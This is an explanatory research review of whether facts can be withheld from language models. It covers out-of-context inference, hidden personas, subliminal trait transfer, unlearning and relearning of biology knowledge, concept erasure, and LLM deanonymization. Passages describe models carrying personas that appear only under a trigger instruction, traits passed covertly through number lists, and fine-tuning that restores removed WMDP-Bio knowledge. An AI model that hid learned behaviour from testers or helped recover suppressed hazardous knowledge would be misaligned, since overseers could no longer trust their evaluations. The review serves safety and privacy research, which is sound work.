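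To find out whether a model inferred a fact or learned it from a leaked statement, a developer can search the training data for statements of the fact, delete them and train again. If the new model can still state the fact when no statement of it remains in the data, it must have inferred it. This process is slow and expensive, and a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases. The distinction matters because a better classifier can fix a leak, while preventing inference requires removing documents that are harmless on their own. A model may be able to combine many such documents during training, which is called *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, and a filter that checks each document separately would not remove them.

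## Inferring a missing fact from the documents that remain

Inductive out-of-context reasoning is a model's ability to infer a fact from hints in its training documents and use it later without any of those documents in its context. Treutlein and colleagues formally defined this ability and ran the first experiments on it in *Connecting the Dots* (2024).

The definition starts with a hidden value z. One random procedure, φ_T, uses z to generate training documents, and another, φ_E, uses it to generate test questions:

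d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z) and Q ~ φ_E(z).

No document states z. The test questions take a different form from the documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned z. The prompt contains none of the documents, so whatever the model knows about z must be in its weights.

### City 50337

In the best-known experiment, researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements of these cities' distances and directions from known cities. One document gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, so the hidden city lies on a circle centered on Sydney. The distance to a second known city narrows the location to the two points where the circles cross, and a third identifies the right one. To make the task harder, the researchers added noise to the distances and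 used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. There were 25,225 statements, 5,045 for each hidden city.

When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. Guessing among the five cities would score 20%. The models could also combine the answer with what they already knew. No training document in the experiment mentioned food, but when asked what people eat in the unnamed city, the models gave the right food a 57% probability, even when the wrong options came from neighboring countries.

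Four other tasks hid different kinds of values:

| Task | Hidden value | One training document | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | A coin's chance of heads | The outcome of a flip | Low accuracy, but a detectable difference between 70% and 80% |
| Functions | A rule such as x + 14 | One input and its output | Correct definitions for most simple rules |
| Mixture of functions | Which two of five rules are in use | Three inputs and outputs from one unnamed rule | Better than the baseline, but poor |
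| Parity | Several variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether some of them add up to an odd number | 80% probability on the correct values |

Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of documents could have revealed which coin it was. Models trained on the 80% coin assigned a higher probability to the answer "80%" than models trained on the 70% coin did. Treutlein and colleagues could use those probabilities to tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4.

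The parity task is the worst case for a filter that checks documents separately. If three unknown bits add up to an odd number, each is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. As with the two matching coins, a single document has zero mutual information with any one bit, but enough documents together determine all the bits.

The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents directly into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them. The model did worse on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. This comparison is unfair to current models, because the researchers did not let GPT-3.5 reason step by step, and GPT-4 did better in preliminary trials. Still, it means that a developer can't establish what a model will infer from training on a set of documents by putting them in its prompt.

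GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tested on both models. On three of these it was no better at predicting the training data, so its advantage came from making better use of what it had learned. The ability was still unreliable. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of questions, and the models struggled with only slightly more complicated rules. The experiments also made inference easier than in ordinary training, where a few relevant documents are scattered among millions of irrelevant ones. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way.

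Another reason for caution is that GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A model trained on filtered data may never have learned the answer it would need to infer.

### When harmless facts add up to a person

The hidden value can also be a pattern in the model's own behavior. A model may be able to describe a behavior that it learned from examples alone, which *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies as inductive out-of-context reasoning. For instance, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may describe its code as insecure.

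In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a stranger version, which they called weird generalization. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes one of the Betley group's experiments, in which they trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird with one of 208 American bird names that appeared in an 1838 book and are no longer used. After this training, the model adopted a 19th-century persona on unrelated subjects.

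Another dataset contains 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favorite music and his birth in Austria near the German border. No single fact identifies him. Berczi, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these facts for *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. The model gave Hitler's name or biographical details as its own 71% of the time after two passes through the data, and 99% of the time after five.

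They also put the facts in the prompt of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, without any training. With about six facts, the model answered as Hitler half the time. Its average score for giving acceptable answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53.

The change is sudden because the evidence adds up in log-odds. Suppose each fact multiplies the odds of the persona by 4, and six facts bring its probability to 50%. Three facts then give a probability of 1.5% and nine give 98.5%, so someone who tested the model with only three facts would see almost no sign of the persona.

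It is less clear how much of this is inference about a particular person. A reader who tried to replicate the experiment commented on the article that Llama's replies sometimes included a remark that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues agree that the effect of prompts is largely role-play, though their early results suggest that fine-tuning changes the model more deeply. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used similar facts about 15 historical figures and measured how strongly they made a model favor positions that people held in the past. The right person's facts had an effect of 0.88 on the paper's scale and facts about the other 14 figures had an effect of 0.67, so most of the shift didn't require identifying anyone.

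Some collections of facts produce no persona. Bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes had essentially no effect in prompts, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suspect that the facts have to point to a character already familiar from training. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to favor teams from the American South and another to favor teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and without a clear leaning. The models may just have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent. A developer who looks for correlations in the data can therefore miss some inferences and wrongly predict others.

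### Harmless data that makes other data harmful

Clarke and colleagues found that adding innocent documents can lead a model to an inference it rarely drew from the original documents alone. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, only on 600 requests that carried the name "Michael" and were answered with archaic bird names. When a prompt on another subject mentioned Michael, the model adopted a 19th-century persona 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%.

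Their explanation is a simple regression model:

strength of persona = a × (someone asks for a bird) + b × (Michael is asking).

In the archaic examples, the request is always about birds and always comes from Michael, so the data determines only a + b, the sum of the two effects. Training tends to tie the persona to the bird request, so it doesn't appear when Michael asks about philosophy. The examples with modern names include bird requests without the persona. They push the bird effect, a, toward zero and the Michael effect, b, up, so the persona appears whatever Michael asks about.

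Whether a document is safe depends on what else is in the collection. A filter that tested the 600 archaic examples by training a model on them alone would have approved them. Deleting either those examples or the 20,000 modern ones would have worked.

A developer can also miss a learned persona by asking about it in the wrong context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on the Hitler facts with an added instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. The instruction was meant to keep the persona from spreading. The models identified as Hitler 90% of the time when given the instruction and never without it.

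If developers can't predict which documents will combine, they might still limit how far the result spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give unsafe medical advice and measured how often they also gave unsafe advice on home repairs. When the researchers converted the two rates to a scale based on the normal distribution, the rates followed nearly the same line across models and training settings. Shorter training reduced unsafe repair advice mainly by reducing unsafe medical advice too. Changing only the last three layers of the network gave a line with a slope of 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three, so the models could learn to give unsafe medical advice with less effect on their repair advice. The method did not help with excessive flattery, and the experiments did not test whether it stops a model from inferring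 facts.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Bird names at least look old. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025, the training data shows no visible sign of what the model learns from it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
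2. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how numbers can carry a preference. Instructing the teacher to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed set of values, called a steering vector, to its internal representations. The vector makes the teacher favor cats and slightly changes which numbers it chooses. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar vector, which makes it favor cats too. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists of numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student.

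The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, because other models represent cats differently. The lists contain information about the teacher's preference, but a human reader or an unrelated classifier cannot extract it.

This limits the danger for data filtering. Developers have little reason to expect subliminal learning if they train a filtered model from scratch and then have an unrelated model write its practice conversations, as talkie's developers did. Ordinary leaks are more likely. The risk of subliminal learning is greater when teacher and student are copies of the same model.

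The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the weights (a method called LoRA), but not when they adjusted all the weights. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt (standing instructions) used in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose exact method is not public.

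Again, testing the suspicious data alone may give false reassurance. Clarke and colleagues trained a student on 5,000 number lists from a teacher told to answer only in German, and the student never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists, it answered in German 72% of the time when prompts mentioned the name attached to the German teacher's lists.

Using data that no teacher wrote does not rule out subliminal learning either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing documents by how well they agree with an instructed teacher. Looking for one particular trait may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits instead. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), several earlier detection and prevention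 methods require knowing the trait in advance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead identifies traits from changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data.

### Could a model rediscover what its library leaves out?

The models had already learned about cats, Paris and Hitler before the experiments began. Inferring a withheld scientific discovery is harder because the answer is missing from the training data.

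The obvious test is to train a model on text from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery. Models such as talkie make this possible, but they are weak by current standards. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's assistant version scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. If talkie failed to derive relativity, a stronger model might still do so from the same books. A success would also be ambiguous unless the developers could rule out that later text had leaked into the training data.

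Researchers can test stronger models by disguising a known result. If they rename force, mass and distance as p, q and r, a model can't use familiar words to find the law of gravity. It may still recognize the shape of the equation, so a better test also changes the law. Treutlein and colleagues did something similar in their function task, where each rule had a random six-letter name and, in one version, added or subtracted an arbitrary number of up to 1,000. GPT-3.5 could still output rules such as x + 883. It is unlikely to have memorized that rule under that name, so this was derivation rather than recognition, although the derivation was very simple.

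Some missing quantities are easy to derive because a known law connects them to visible ones. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a program compared the charge entering and leaving a simulated process and inferred that 1.192 units per event were missing, close to the withheld value of 1.200. The paper also shows that a standard test of predictive success can be misleading when used to score discoveries. A theory that reduced every state of a system to zero passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems because it correctly predicted that zero would remain zero.

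Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, tested models on discoveries that were new to them. They fine-tuned two models on a November 2024 version of a materials database. The models then received the chemical elements, desired properties and partial structure of materials added to the database between then and September 2025, and had to give each material's exact formula. In a second task, the models had to find the change to a DNA sequence that would produce a specified pattern of activity.

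The researchers varied the proportion of *monofacts*, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. In the materials task, a monofact was a combination of elements with only one example. Both models made more discoveries in both tasks as the training data contained more monofacts, even when the researchers kept the number of different combinations fixed.

The theory behind this comes from a method for estimating how many species a naturalist has missed. If 200 of 1,000 captured animals belong to species caught only once, the next animal has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, many facts seen once suggest that many true facts remain unseen. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that, under their assumptions,

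expected probability of a discovery ≤ β × (m + c + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N)),

where m is the monofact rate, N is the number of training documents and c measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. β is the highest probability that any plausible but unseen statement is true, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With m = 20%, β = 50%, N = 10,000, δ = 5% and a perfectly calibrated model, discoveries can make up at most about 12% of what the model generates.

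The bound is of limited use to someone trying to hide one fact. It covers all discoveries together, so the dangerous one could be among the 12%, and β is hard to estimate in practice. The experimental pattern also disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data three or five times, which made the models less well calibrated.

Some researchers think language models cannot make certain discoveries. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein could not have found general relativity by looking for patterns in data, because Newton's theory fit almost every measurement. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's physical assumptions, but could not invent those assumptions without something like his ability to imagine physical experiences.

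Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that Max Planck needed no such experience to propose that energy comes in discrete units. He was responding to a calculation that predicted infinite energy. They also cite an objection that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route. Balani and Panda still agree that current models can't make such leaps, because a model faces no consequences for being wrong.

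Neither of these arguments about how discoveries happen gives a designer a safe boundary. Even if Zahavy is right, the remaining documents may supply the assumptions and leave only the deduction, which models do very well. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that in 2026 frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and to a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that breaks down in finite time. No training document could have contained these results, because nobody knew them. Removing a known theorem from the training data but leaving the mathematics it follows from would offer little protection against such models.

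### What a filter would have to remove

To prevent inference, a filter has to limit the combined evidence in the documents it keeps. Suppose the odds that a hidden fact is true start at 1 to 1,000,000, and 2,000 independent documents each multiply them by 1.01. Together they raise the odds to about 440 to 1 in favor. To keep the odds below 1 to 1,000, the filter would have to remove about 1,300 of these documents, even though removing any one of them makes almost no difference.

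The filter would not have to be perfect. If it missed 2% of the 2,000 documents, the remaining 40 would raise the odds by only about half. One missed document that states the fact outright could raise them far more. But the filter has to recognize weak evidence to remove it, and a document that changes the odds by 1% may look like any other page of chemistry.

For City 50337, removing the general knowledge that connects the evidence to the answer would do more damage, because deleting the locations of the known cities would ruin the model's knowledge of geography. For a toxin, ordinary chemistry may be both the evidence and the general knowledge.

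A developer can test whether a filter has removed enough by training models on the remaining documents and asking them about the fact in many ways, including with prompts that resemble the training data. If a model does better than one trained without relevant evidence, the developer has to remove another group of documents and retrain. Small models would take less compute to train, but they may miss inferences that a larger one would make, as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests. If stopping the inference would require removing documents that the model needs for its work, filtering alone cannot hide the fact.

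## Removing a fact from a trained model

A developer who finds that a trained model has learned something it shouldn't have can retrain it on filtered data, which costs about as much as the original training, or try to change the existing model. Unlearning adjusts the model's weights, while concept erasure edits its internal representations of each input so that later layers cannot extract a chosen attribute from them. Unlearning suits general knowledge, such as how to make a toxin, and erasure suits facts about a particular input, such as a patient's sex.

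### Two ways to unlearn

Most unlearning methods need a forget set, which contains text on the unwanted subject, and a retain set of ordinary text. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a simple method called gradient difference:

1. Measure the model's loss on a batch of forget text. The loss is high when the model gives the actual next tokens a low probability.
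2. Measure its loss on a batch of retain text.
3. Adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces −(forget loss) + (retain loss).
4. Repeat until the model predicts the forget text badly and the retain text well.

The forget loss has no upper limit, so the adjustments can keep damaging the model after it has forgotten the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a version without the retain text on Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights. The model's score on WMDP-Bio, the test related to biological weapons, fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. But its score on school mathematics problems also fell, from 85.8% to zero.

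Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles what the model computes partway through:

1. Choose one layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed.
2. Run forget text through the model and record the representation φ(t) of each token t at that layer.
3. Run retain text through both the model and an untouched copy.
4. Adjust some of the weights to reduce

average of ‖φ(t) − cu‖² over forget tokens + α × average of ‖φ(t) − φ_copy(t)‖² over retain tokens.

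The number c sets how far RMU shifts the model's internal representation of the forget text, and α sets how strongly it protects everything else. The model ends up representing text on the unwanted subject with nearly the same meaningless pattern, which leaves little usable information for the later layers. On Qwen3.5, RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 44.1% and left the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, at 82.4%.

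### How the knowledge comes back

Jin and colleagues then trained the RMU model on just 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life-science sections removed. Its WMDP-Bio score rose to 78.3%. Text without biology is unlikely to have taught the model that much biology, so RMU must have left most of the knowledge in the weights and only made it harder to use.

RMU adds little protection even to a model that has seen little of the subject. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models trained on data filtered to remove medical documents. Restoring their medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took only 34% to 47% more fine-tuning text than after filtering alone.

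A model can quickly relearn what was removed even if its outputs almost exactly match those of a model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched the oracle's in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one relearned the language much faster, a difference that no test of the models' answers could have revealed beforehand.

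A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the oracle in the same way relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, then distills it into a student that starts from random weights. The student learns the abilities that the teacher displays but mostly doesn't learn the suppressed ones. This is consistent with the experiments on subliminal learning, where hidden traits rarely passed between models that started from different weights.

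Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random noise.

Here α sets the amount of damage and β the size of the noise. With more damage, the model took more computation to repair and resisted relearning better. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data. Results were weaker on a two-billion-weight model from Google, whose MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired it with too little text, about 0.015% as much as its original training used.

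### Storing a subject in a removable part

A developer can also plan for removal during training by confining a subject to weights that are easy to delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small share of each layer's weights for the unwanted subject, here biology. Text labeled as biology changes only the reserved weights. They switch the reserved weights off for text labeled as something else, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label passes through the whole network and can change all of it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

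They tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. The model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science articles needed 92 million. The method took about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

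This method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates mistakes in the labels. Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject, they also absorb much of what the model learns from unlabeled text on that subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The score was the share of ordinary training that would produce the same performance on a removed subject, so lower is better. With half of the labels missing, filtering scored 0.85 and removing the modules scored 0.60. Removing the modules was clearly better, but it left much of the model's ability in the removed subjects. Some of that ability is general skill with language, which no method should remove.

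The same model can also serve different users, since a virologist could get the virology module while everyone else gets the model without it. Four modules allow 16 combinations. Roland and colleagues found that the method gave results close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They do not know whether later training as an assistant would weaken the separation.

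Both methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead move knowledge within a model that has already been trained, if it is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The researchers add eight experts to each layer, copied from the ones the router picks more often for biology text than for ordinary text. They then train the model further, updating only the new experts on biology text and only the old ones on ordinary text. Finally, they delete the new experts.

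After deletion alone, Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% on WMDP-Bio, because much of the knowledge was still in the old experts and in parts that every token uses. A light round of RMU lowered the score to 32.4%. The table shows the results after the 250 million tokens of ordinary training.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
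| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Removable experts, put back during training and then deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| Removable experts, deleted before training | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |

The 42.8% is among the strongest results of 2026, but it applies to a developer who still has the deleted experts and can put them back to absorb any biology the model picks up. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the relevant figure for them is 63.0%, which is 60% of the way back to the original score. An attacker would also train the model on biology, which this test did not do. On another model, Intern-S2, the score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even with the experts put back.

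### Deleting a fact that other facts imply

Suppose unlearning worked perfectly on any fact the developer named. The model could still work out the fact from others. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use family relationships to study this. In a small family based on their example, a developer wants a model to forget that Wyatt is Camila's child. The model also knows that:

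- Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Wyatt's sister is Ruth.
- Ruth's mother is Camila.

The fact about Wyatt's mother implies the target by itself. The two facts about Xavier imply it together, and so do the two about Ruth. The family rules behind these inferences would fail for stepchildren and half-siblings, but Wu and colleagues treat them as certain. To remove the target and prevent it from being inferred, the developer has to delete the target, the fact about Wyatt's mother, one of the facts about Xavier and one of the facts about Ruth. There are four equally good ways to choose these four deletions.

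*Deep unlearning* means removing enough facts that the rest no longer imply the target. Wu and colleagues measure it by recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of facts that the method deleted from a smallest set whose removal would achieve deep unlearning. If there are several such sets, they use the one that gives the highest recall. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still knows. If a method deleted the target, the fact about Wyatt's mother and one fact about Ruth, its recall would be 75%, and the model could still infer the target through Xavier.

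The researchers invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about their jobs, birthplaces and years of birth. They taught these facts to four language models and wrote 48 rules of inference. Then they tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. Blocking all the ways to infer a single fact could require more than 10 deletions.

None of the methods reached 80% on both measures. The best result came from applying gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the target fact, to Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. When recall was at least 80%, accuracy was 77%, so the model lost roughly 160 unrelated facts, out of about 700 facts in total, to remove one. Most of the lost facts were about other family relationships, while facts about jobs and birthplaces survived better. Even 80% recall may not be enough, since the model can sometimes still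 deduce the target fact if one fact from a smallest sufficient set remains.

Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of accuracy. A developer who tested the model by asking about Camila's children would conclude that the method had worked.

The models in the experiment above are old and small. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses larger models, with 27 and 31 billion weights, and facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still be able to infer it from knowing that they have the same parents. The method searches for such routes to the deleted fact by questioning the model and by reading names from its intermediate layers that do not appear in its answers. It then deletes the set of facts that blocks every route and in which the model has the lowest total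 confidence. If a route relied on two facts, and the model were 95% sure that Xavier is Camila's husband but 70% sure that he is Wyatt's father, the method would delete the second. Wang and colleagues report that this makes the model forget more deeply than deleting the target fact alone, and does less damage than deleting every supporting fact.

The method can only block routes that the search finds. It also checks each route separately, requiring the confidence of the route's weakest fact to be below a threshold, so many weak routes could still add up to strong evidence.

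Family relationships also follow unusually clear rules. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six kinds of reasoning that can recover a deleted fact, including eliminating the alternatives and using another name for the same thing. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives an example in which the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano is removed from a model, but the model retains the facts that Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The developer could also delete the fact about Fuji's crater, but deleting the one about craters in general would make the model worse at geology.

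### Erasing an attribute from representations

Concept erasure doesn't require a search for supporting facts, because it changes the numbers the model uses to represent its input. *LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which prevents linear readers from recovering the erased concept. A linear reader multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

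Let X be the representation and Z the attribute. The paper proves that a linear reader can do no better than ignoring X, by any convex measure of error, exactly when

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = 0 for every component i of X and every category j of Z.

This is equivalent to every group having the same average representation. The proof uses the fact that, if error is measured by a convex function, a linear reader's average error on a group is at least its error on the group's average representation. If these averages are identical, the reader cannot use them to tell the groups apart.

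To meet the condition with the smallest possible change to X, LEACE computes

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P picks out the part correlated with Z, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from x.

Suppose that Z and N are unrelated, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a representation consists of two numbers, Z + N and N. Replacing the first number with zero would erase Z, but it would also discard a copy of N, which might be useful for something else. The average squared change would be 2. LEACE uses the second number to estimate how much of the first is due to Z and subtracts only that, which leaves N in both positions. The average squared change is then 1.

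The guarantee does not cover nonlinear readers. Suppose a representation consists of two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, and the attribute Z is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. As with the two matching coins, either bit alone reveals nothing about Z, so its covariance with Z is zero. With no correlation to remove, P is zero and r(x) = x, so LEACE changes nothing. But |X₁ − X₂| always equals Z, and neural networks can easily compute it, so the model's later layers could recover the attribute.

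*LEACE* therefore also proposes applying the eraser at every layer. If a later layer computed |X₁ − X₂|, the result would correlate with Z, and the eraser at that layer would remove it. But the two original bits would still pass through, and any nonlinear reader that received them could repeat the calculation.

Even some simple readers can still recover an attribute after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no attribute, and that a linear score can still rank people by the attribute when the group averages are equal. For example, a score might always be 0 for patients without diabetes, while for patients with diabetes it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but if the groups are the same size, guessing "diabetes" whenever the score is positive is right 95% of the time. Other erasure methods aim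 to make the representation fully independent of the attribute, which would stop every reader. In the example with two bits, this would destroy at least some of the information in the bits.

### Race in X-rays

In medical imaging, it can be hard to find what an eraser should remove. Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients and tested each network on new patients from the same collection and from the other two.

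The results are areas under the curve (AUC), here the probability that the network scores a random Black patient higher for "Black" than a random patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5. The networks scored 0.94 to 0.99 on their own collections and 0.96 to 0.98 on the others, so they had not merely learned patterns specific to one hospital.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the proxy. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the images, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC at 0.94 or higher. But a network trained on data with an equal mix of diseases scored 0.75, so disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

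Degrading the images made race harder to predict, but not impossible. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones. Predictions were still better than chance with images of 4 by 4 pixels. The networks also performed well when the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, leaving images that the radiologists could not recognize as X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of an image was nearly as informative as the whole. A designer who tried to hide race by blurring X-rays would probably make them useless for diagnosis long before succeeding.

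Gichoya and colleagues conclude that removing the features that reveal race is unlikely to work, and recommend checking whether a system performs equally well for each racial group. This check requires recording patients' race. LEACE would also require this, because it has to calculate the correlation it removes.

A later paper, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, reports that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The networks seemed to predict race by first estimating other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data, so ordinary proxies may explain most of the race prediction from these videos. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that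 models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, a handful of routine measurements such as pulse and temperature. Neither paper identifies the features that the X-ray networks used, so a designer would still not know which features to remove from the images.

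## Redacting text and personal data before a model reads them

A designer can try to remove revealing details from text before the model receives it, because those details are words that anyone can read. In X-rays, by contrast, Gichoya and colleagues could not find the features that reveal a patient's race. Redacting text leaves the model's general knowledge intact, but people also reveal themselves through details that do not look like identifiers.

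### How few details identify a person

Picking one person out of eight billion takes log₂(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 33 bits of information. Sex supplies about 1 bit, and living in a particular city of 1.8 million people supplies about 12. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite two early demonstrations that a few such details can identify a person. Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and sex could single out 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix movie ratings with public IMDb profiles, using only a few of each person's preferences.

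Simple arithmetic gives a result close to Sweeney's. Suppose a ZIP code has 8,000 residents. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If residents are spread evenly over these, the chance that nobody else in the ZIP code shares a given person's combination is

(1 − 1/58,400)⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 87%.

The close match is partly luck, since real ZIP codes vary in size. If the designer replaces the birth date with the year of birth, only 160 combinations remain, and about 50 residents share each one. A model that needs a patient's age to check a dose loses almost nothing. However, another 5.6 bits would identify one person among those 50, and a job title may supply them.

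### What models infer from ordinary text

Netflix's ratings were already in a table, but ordinary writing could be used in the same way only after someone had read it and noted what it revealed, which was too much work to do for most targets. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that language models could do this reading. According to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots know more about you than you realise* (2026), the models inferred attributes such as location, income, age and sex from conversational text with up to 85% accuracy.

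The newspaper also ran its own small test. Its journalists invented a man called Marcus, wrote questions he might ask a chatbot, and gave only those questions to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. All three correctly inferred many of his traits, including his age, job and nationality. But the journalists knew his traits when they wrote the questions, so they may have included more clues than a real user would.

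Text that a person didn't write can also reveal their traits. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre used language models to infer the traits of 891 people from the Facebook ads they had seen, without any browsing history. Advertisers choose their audiences by traits such as age and interests, so the ads a person sees can indicate those traits.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people rather than only infer their traits. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names on LinkedIn. They removed names, links and usernames from descriptions of these users but kept details such as institutions and interests. The agent, which could search the web, correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

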